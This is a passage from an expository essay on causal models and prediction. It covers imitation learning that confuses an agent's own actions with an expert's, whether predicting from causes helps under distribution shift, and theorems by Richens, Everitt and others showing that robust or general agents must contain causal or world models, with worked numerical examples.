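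The error can compound over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with a probability of 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. A somewhat unreliable expert pulls the best arm with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Losing is three times as likely if another arm is best, so the odds of arm 3 against any other arm should fall to a third. But if the imitator also counts its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds by another 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double instead.

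In one run of 20 rounds, an imitator that made this error chose arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was the best. In another it mostly chose arm 2, and only in the third did it settle on arm 1. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it mostly chose arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubled odds explain why the imitators got stuck.

The error does no harm if nothing hidden influences both the expert's actions and the outcomes, or if the observations soon reveal what is hidden. For example, a player who can see through the boxes learns nothing from the choice of box. Ortega and colleagues warn that language models can make the same mistake when they continue text they partly wrote. In their imagined example, a restaurant's chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier answer as evidence about the menu.

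Hutter co-wrote the paper, and its conclusion fits his earlier view that active systems don't reduce to induction systems. Sequence prediction can still be used, provided the predictor treats chosen and observed items as different symbols. A history of three binary items then has 64 possible forms instead of 8, and the predictor has to learn what follows each one.

This is feasible when an expert is available. After the learner makes its own choice, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Recordings alone don't allow this. If the learner opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may be elsewhere in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that more recordings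 wouldn't solve the problem, even if they included every possible game. The learner needs hypotheses about the hidden factors behind the expert's choices, and how to build these into training was still an open question when Ortega and colleagues wrote.

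## Does prediction under changed conditions require a causal model?

A forecaster can predict storms from a barometer without knowing what moves the needle, because the readings and the storms keep arising in the same way. But conditions can change after a predictor has learned, as when a hospital uses one trained on another hospital's patients or replaces its measuring equipment. A change between learning and use in the process that generates the data is called a *distribution shift*. A common argument for causal models is that forecasts based on causes stay accurate under these shifts, while forecasts based on other correlations may fail.

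### Two predictors

Suppose a doctor wants to estimate how severe a patient's infection is (Y). She knows the dose of germs the patient received (X₁), which is a cause of the severity, and the result of a blood test (X₂), which is an effect of it. In suitable units,

Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 0.25

If she uses only the dose, her best forecast is X₁ itself, with an expected squared error of 1. If she uses both the dose and the test, her best forecast is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. The test gets four times the weight of the dose because its noise has a quarter of the variance of the noise in Y. The error of this forecast combines 0.2 times the noise in Y with 0.8 times the noise in the test, so the expected squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2.

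Now the hospital switches to a cheaper test, whose noise has variance v. The first forecast still has an error of 1. The second has an error of 0.04 + 0.64v if the doctor keeps the old weights. If she knows v, she can change the weights to v/(1 + v) for the dose and 1/(1 + v) for the test, which gives an error of v/(1 + v).

| Variance of the test's noise | Dose only | Both, old weights | Both, adjusted weights |
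|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.60 | 0.80 |

With the old weights, using the test remains better than relying on causes alone until its noise has six times the original variance. The choice therefore depends on how large a shift the forecast must handle.

If the doctor has to fix the weights in advance and knows only that v won't exceed 4, she can compromise by giving the dose a weight of 0.8 and the test a weight of 0.2. Her error is then at most 0.8, which is better than using the dose alone. The higher the limit on v, the less weight she should give the test, but she should ignore the test entirely only if v has no limit.

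The kind of shift matters as well as its size. If the testing machine breaks and prints numbers unrelated to the patient, the forecast with the old weights has an error of at least 1, with no upper limit. But when the change affects Y directly, an effect of Y can be a more reliable guide than its cause. For example, if a new strain of the germ makes every infection more severe by 2 units, the error of the dose-only forecast rises from 1 to 5 because the dose doesn't reflect the extra severity. The test does reflect it, so the error of the forecast that uses the test rises only from 0.2 to 0.36.

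### The case for using causes only

The case for causes starts from a principle about mechanisms. Once we know all the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nobody interferes with Y itself. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this principle into a method for finding causes, called *invariant causal prediction*. It uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals:

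1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of Y given those features is the same in all the environments.
3. Keep only the features that belong to every set that passes.

The full set of direct causes should pass the method's test, so any feature the method keeps should be a direct cause. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of related methods, describes the similar aim of finding features such that the target's distribution, given those features, is stable across environments.

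Suppose a second hospital's test has a noise variance of 4, and its patients received larger doses. The dose alone passes, because severity equals dose plus the same noise in both hospitals. The dose and the test together fail, because the best weights change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2. The test alone also fails, and so does the empty set, because infections are more severe at the second hospital. The method correctly identifies the dose as a cause. But if patients at the two hospitals had received similar doses, the empty set would also have passed. No feature belongs to the empty set, so the method would have identified no causes. It can detect a cause only if the environments differ in ways that make every set without that cause fail.

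The principle also yields a guarantee for forecasts, which Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), set out before testing it. Among all predictors, the one based on the true causal relationship has the lowest worst-case error when interventions can set the features to any values. The infection example shows why. Suppose the forecast is aX₁ + bX₂, and someone sets the dose to x₁ and the test result to x₂. The expected squared error is then

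1 + ((1 − a)x₁ − bx₂)²

Unless a = 1 and b = 0, some choice of x₁ and x₂ makes the error as large as we like. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves out the test, and the error is then always 1.

The guarantee holds only if the features include all the direct causes of Y and the shift does not change the mechanism that produces Y. It also covers only the worst case, and Nastl and Hardt note that other predictors can do much better under mild interventions. In their simulations, predictors that used only causes did best only after a strong shift.

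### A test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt then asked whether real shifts are the kind that favour predicting from causes. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The people in each dataset fall into groups called domains, and a model learns from some domains and makes predictions in another. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups.

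Relying on published research, official sources and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features in each task:

- **Causal features** almost certainly influence the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal features** also include those that plausibly influence the target and those where influence may run both ways. Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but treatment with insulin can cause weight gain.
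- **Anti-causal features** are effects of the target, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.

The numbers of features vary widely:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the domains they had learned from and in the new one. This might be expected, since four or five features contain less information than dozens or thousands. But the models with all the features also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to the new domain, within the margin of error. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains too. The differences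 varied considerably in size, and the accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot for new domains span about one percentage point for diabetes and about 20 for income.

The study also tested learning methods designed to find stable relationships. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, these methods usually did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or selected features that worked no better than the arguably causal ones.

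Nastl and Hardt stress that these results don't contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data of this type, and that proponents of causal methods now need to present real datasets on which those methods succeed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features chosen as causal did not have the stable relationships to the target expected of causes. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many features labelled causal were among those whose relationship to the target changed most between domains. Examples are place of birth and race in the income task, and age in a public health insurance task. Many features labelled non-causal had relationships that changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the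 labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables influenced the results. In either case, models that used all the features benefited from the stable ones.

They add a simulation in which the outcome is

y = ax + s · (b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise of variance 1

where x is the causal feature and the r's are called non-causal. During training, s is 1. If s stays at 1, the model with all the features predicts better, and if s becomes −1, the model with only x does. To put numbers on this, suppose the sum in brackets has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to x. The model with all the features then has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with only x has 1 + s². The errors are 1 and 2 before the shift, and 5 and 2 after a complete reversal. They are equal at s = ½, so the other features have to lose half their influence before it pays to ignore them. The example is a little odd, because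 the equation computes y from the r's. They therefore act like causes whose effect reverses, rather than like symptoms.

The reply by Machlanski and colleagues explains the result but does not overturn it. They accept that models with all the features did better, and note that doctors often have good reason to predict an illness from its symptoms. They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features had stable relationships before calling them causal. But invariant causal prediction includes that check, and it did no better. Unrecorded causes may well be to blame, and if they are, anyone who predicts from causes alone will face the same obstacle in most data about people. For shifts like these, the evidence favours using whatever predicts well, and a forecaster can do that without knowing which features are causes.

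### Knowing what has changed

A doctor who knows how the test has changed can adjust the weights, which works better than choosing fixed ones. Her error then stays below 1 however bad the test gets, as the last column of the infection table shows. But to adjust the weights correctly, she has to know the direction of causation.

Suppose she hears only that X₂ now contains additional random noise of variance 3.75. If the severity affects the test, the noise makes the test less informative, and she should change the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. If X₂ affected Y instead, the noise would pass through X₂ into Y, so their old relationship would still hold and she should keep the weights at 0.2 and 0.8. We know that blood tests don't cause infections, but for less familiar variables we may not be able to determine the direction of causation from the old data. The chains X₁ → Y → X₂ and X₂ → Y → X₁ are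 Markov equivalent, and if all three variables are normally distributed, both can fit the data exactly.

Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this into a general theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that any agent (their term for a decision-maker, human or machine) that responds well to a large enough set of known shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

### The terms of the theorem

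The environment is a *causal Bayesian network*, a causal graph together with each variable's probabilities given its direct causes. An agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision D. A *policy* is a rule that gives the decision for each possible observation. The *utility* U is a number that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. A forecast can be treated as a decision whose utility is minus the loss.

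*Regret* here is how much less expected utility a policy gets than the best policy for the same environment. After a shift, that means the best policy for the new conditions.

A *local intervention* changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. It could set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap 0 and 1. A *mixture* of local interventions applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with given probabilities. Adding noise to a measurement is a mixture, since it adds a randomly chosen number.

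Richens and Everitt make these assumptions:

- **The variables include all common causes.** The agent doesn't have to observe them. Each variable also has finitely many possible values.
- **The decision doesn't affect the environment.** It can affect the utility directly but not through any other variable, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. They call such a task *unmediated*.
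- **The best policy depends on the environment.** If one policy were best under all conditions, an agent could follow it and know nothing.
- **The utility function is known.** Whoever reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve.
- **The agent knows which shift has occurred.** It has to respond without any further learning under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt point out that responding to unknown shifts is at least as hard, since an agent that can do it could simply ignore the extra information.

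They then prove that the best policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average never changes which decision is best, so it can't be inferred from the policies.

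### Reading probabilities from decisions

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. The barometer example shows how this works. Low pressure occurs on 30 percent of days. It raises the probability of a storm from 0.1 to 0.8 and the probability of a low reading from 0.1 to 0.9. A forecaster answers "storm" or "no storm" and gets a utility of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The forecaster never sees the pressure and, for now, doesn't see the reading either.

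Suppose someone forces the pressure to be low. The best answer is then "storm", but from this we learn only that the probability of a storm is above one half. To find the exact probability, we mix in a second intervention that has a different best answer. With probability q someone forces the pressure low, and with probability 1 − q someone prevents any storm. (Nobody can do this to real weather, but the theorem concerns forecasters who would know how to respond if someone did.) The probability of a storm is now 0.8q, so the best answer changes at q = 0.625, where this equals one half. Anyone who sees the answer change there can calculate that the probability of a storm under low pressure is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

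If the best answer to the original intervention is "no storm", we mix in an intervention that forces a storm. A change at q then means that the original probability of a storm is 1 − 0.5/q. This gives:

| First intervention | Second intervention | Answer changes at q | Storm probability under the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the pressure low | Prevent a storm | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Keep the pressure from being low | Force a storm | 0.556 | 0.1 |
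| Push the needle to low | Force a storm | 0.725 | 0.31 |
| Push the needle to high | Force a storm | 0.725 | 0.31 |

The last two rows are the same, so the needle has no effect on storms. If the forecaster believed the needle caused storms, the answers would change at 0.76 and 0.58 instead, and only the first would require preventing a storm rather than forcing one. Responses to forced needles can distinguish these two beliefs, which passive data can't do.

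We can get the remaining probabilities in a similar way. When someone pushes the needle, the pressure still varies naturally, so the storm probability of 0.31 must equal 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), where p is the share of days with low pressure. This gives p = 0.3. To find out how the pressure affects the needle, we show the forecaster the needle and look at the answers when it reads low. Suppose that with probability q someone forces both low pressure and a storm, and with probability 1 − q someone pushes the needle to low and prevents a storm. The probability of a low reading and a storm is then 0.9q, and the probability of a low reading and no storm is 1 − q. The forecaster's answer changes where these are equal, at q ≈ 0.526, so the ratio (1 − q)/q gives 0.9, the probability that the needle reads low when the pressure is low.

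The forecaster's one-word answers thus contain the entire model of the pressure, the needle and the storm. Richens and Everitt find each switching point by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent gives each answer. Their general proof begins with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to more distant causes, using interventions to hold other variables fixed. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition, that an agent that keeps its utility high under every disturbance must account for the direct causes of utility, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

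### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents don't respond perfectly, so Richens and Everitt prove a second version that allows regret of up to δ after every shift. The reconstructed probabilities are then approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

In the first row of the table, the two answers have expected utilities of 0.8q and 1 − 0.8q. These differ by no more than 0.05 when q is between 0.594 and 0.656, so a forecaster with a regret of up to 0.05 could give either answer in that range. The reconstructed probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. A cause that changed the probability of a storm by only 0.01 couldn't be detected from these answers, so the reconstructed graph may leave it out.

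Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can work out a low-regret policy for every such shift, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables that the method had to recover from decisions alone.

### What the agent must have learned

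Richens and Everitt's conclusion that the agent "must have learned" a causal model means that its policy contains the same information as one, not that the agent stores a graph or reasons with it. A clerk with a book that listed the best answer for every shift would satisfy the theorem without understanding anything. However, there are infinitely many mixtures, so the book would be infinitely long, while the barometer model needs only five probabilities. An agent with limited memory would have to store something more compact, although the theorem doesn't specify what.

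Richens and Everitt cite evidence that trained predictors sometimes contain such a representation. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even for boards that could not have occurred in training. This is more direct evidence than a test of predictions alone, but Othello has simple, fixed rules. We probably can't expect the same result for every predictor, since the network that predicted orbits did so without using Newton's law.

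One might object that the theorem assumes its conclusion, since an agent that does well after every possible intervention must be able to answer many causal questions. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent only has to track one quantity, its utility. This does not obviously require knowing how hidden variables affect one another, and the barometer calculation shows how much one-word answers can reveal. They contrast their theorem with the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The 1970 theorem proves only that some best controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

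The reply is convincing about the mathematics, but the objection still helps show where the theorem applies. The theorem's conclusion is strong because it requires success under interventions on every variable in the environment, including unobserved ones.

### Where ordinary prediction differs

Ordinary prediction satisfies several of the assumptions. Forecasting a storm doesn't affect the weather, and the best forecast depends on conditions. Richens and Everitt give classification and regression as examples of unmediated tasks. But most forecasters don't have to do well after every shift without further learning, which is the demand that makes a causal model necessary.

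A forecaster whose predictions must hold under fewer shifts needs to know less. If the only possible fault is a jammed needle, the forecaster only needs to know that the needle doesn't affect storms and that storms occur on 31 percent of days. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Some shifts, such as a change in which cases enter the data, are hard to represent as interventions, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

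The chance to keep learning makes an even larger difference. Suppose the needle jams at "low" for 1,000 days. A forecaster who keeps giving storms a probability of 0.66 loses about 360 bits more than one whose causal model gives the correct probability of 0.31. But a forecaster who notices that the needle has stopped moving and starts a fresh count of storms, using Laplace's rule, loses only about 5 bits more than the one with the causal model.

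Those few bits matter when early mistakes do serious harm or feedback never arrives. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She can't try out random decisions on them. To judge their risks from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no learning method can guarantee good forecasts after all of these shifts, however much data it has. Passive data from a single environment usually don't determine the causal model. Data from the new conditions can help, even without the outcomes. For instance, if an illness causes symptoms, a change in how common the illness is will change how common the symptoms are, which is a clue to the direction of causation.

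Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to a 2022 analysis, had not improved understanding of how proteins fold. They argue that a sufficiently robust system could improve understanding, because people could always extract a causal model from it by observing its decisions under many interventions. This is not guaranteed for a system that is accurate only under ordinary conditions.

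### Decisions that change the environment

Many decisions affect the environment. For example, a driver who changes lanes alters the traffic. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to these *mediated* decisions, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

They had listed their assumptions in a workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025). As before, the agent has to respond to all mixtures of local interventions, and whoever reconstructs the model has to know the utility function. Here, though, the agent's policies have to be the best possible, not just close to it. The reconstruction also starts with some causal knowledge:

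- which variables the agent sees before deciding
- which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities
- what else directly affects those variables
- all the arrows among these variables

One example is a sprinkler controlled by an agent that knows only the month. The agent gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. Under these assumptions, we already know how the sprinkler and rain affect the grass, and the agent's decisions could then reveal how likely rain is in each month. The method therefore recovers the rest of the environment, but not the direct effects of the agent's own actions, which are often what people most want to know.

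The calculation is otherwise the same as for the barometer. In a worked example, an agent has to match a hidden variable A, which is 0 with probability 0.7 when a variable B is set to 0. Mixing in an intervention that sets A to 1 changes the best decision at q = 5/7, and dividing 0.5 by 5/7 recovers the probability of 0.7. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that, under suitable conditions, one robust agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct a shared environment and work out the best policies for the other agents in it. They also apply the method to tasks with many steps and hidden states.

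In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan study shifts that the agent doesn't know about. Their agent already has a causal model. The agent assigns probabilities to both the possible interventions and the hidden state of the environment, and updates them by Bayes's rule after each observation. It works like a mixture predictor whose models are the same causal model under different interventions. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the calculation keeps a mathematical form that standard planning methods can handle.

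Their agent can't always tell which intervention has occurred. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads 75 percent of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning every tail into heads and half of the heads into tails. The results look the same, so a forecaster who only wants to predict the next toss doesn't need to know which it is. The difference would matter if the original coin changed too. If it began to land heads every time, the first intervention would give 100 percent heads and the second 50 percent.

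### Generalizing across goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues ask what an agent must know if its goals change but its environment stays the same. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees the current one. The environment's *transition function* P(s′ | s, a), which never changes, gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent has at least two actions, and from any state it can reach any other through some sequence of actions.

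A goal can consist of several steps in a fixed order, such as reaching a workshop and then repairing a machine. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the largest number of steps in any alternative. The theorem concerns agents whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal of depth up to n. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

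√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = ½ and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. However, it may know very little about rare events, because for P = 0.001 the limit at n = 101 is about 0.005, or five times the probability.

The proof again relies on choices between alternatives. Suppose a robot will pull a lever 100 times, and each pull opens a door with the same unknown probability. The robot must first commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If the robot chooses well, then as k increases, it will switch from the second goal to the first when k is near 100 times the probability.

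One-step goals don't reveal this. If the robot only wants the door open immediately, it pulls whichever of two levers works more often, so it makes the same choice whether the levers work 60 and 50 percent of the time or 90 and 10 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state place no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even when every choice is optimal.

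This theorem recovers a weaker model than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. It gives the results of the agent's actions, but not the causal relations among variables within a state. Suppose each day's state consists of the pressure, the needle's position and whether there is a storm, and the robot can only choose whether to carry an umbrella. The transition function gives the probability of each possible state for the next day. Those probabilities can be the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle changes the pressure. Each goal would then have the same best policy in both cases, so we couldn't tell which is true from the robot's policies, whatever goals it was given. If the robot could also push the needle, the transition function would include the result, and the two hypotheses would give different probabilities.

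A sequence predictor that forecasts the next state from the current state and action is estimating the transition function. The 2025 theorem therefore shows that pursuing many long goals requires good prediction of what follows each action, but not that this prediction requires further knowledge of causes. To learn the transition function, the predictor needs a record of which actions the agent took in which states. Because the agent sees the whole state, no hidden variable can bias the estimated effects of those actions.
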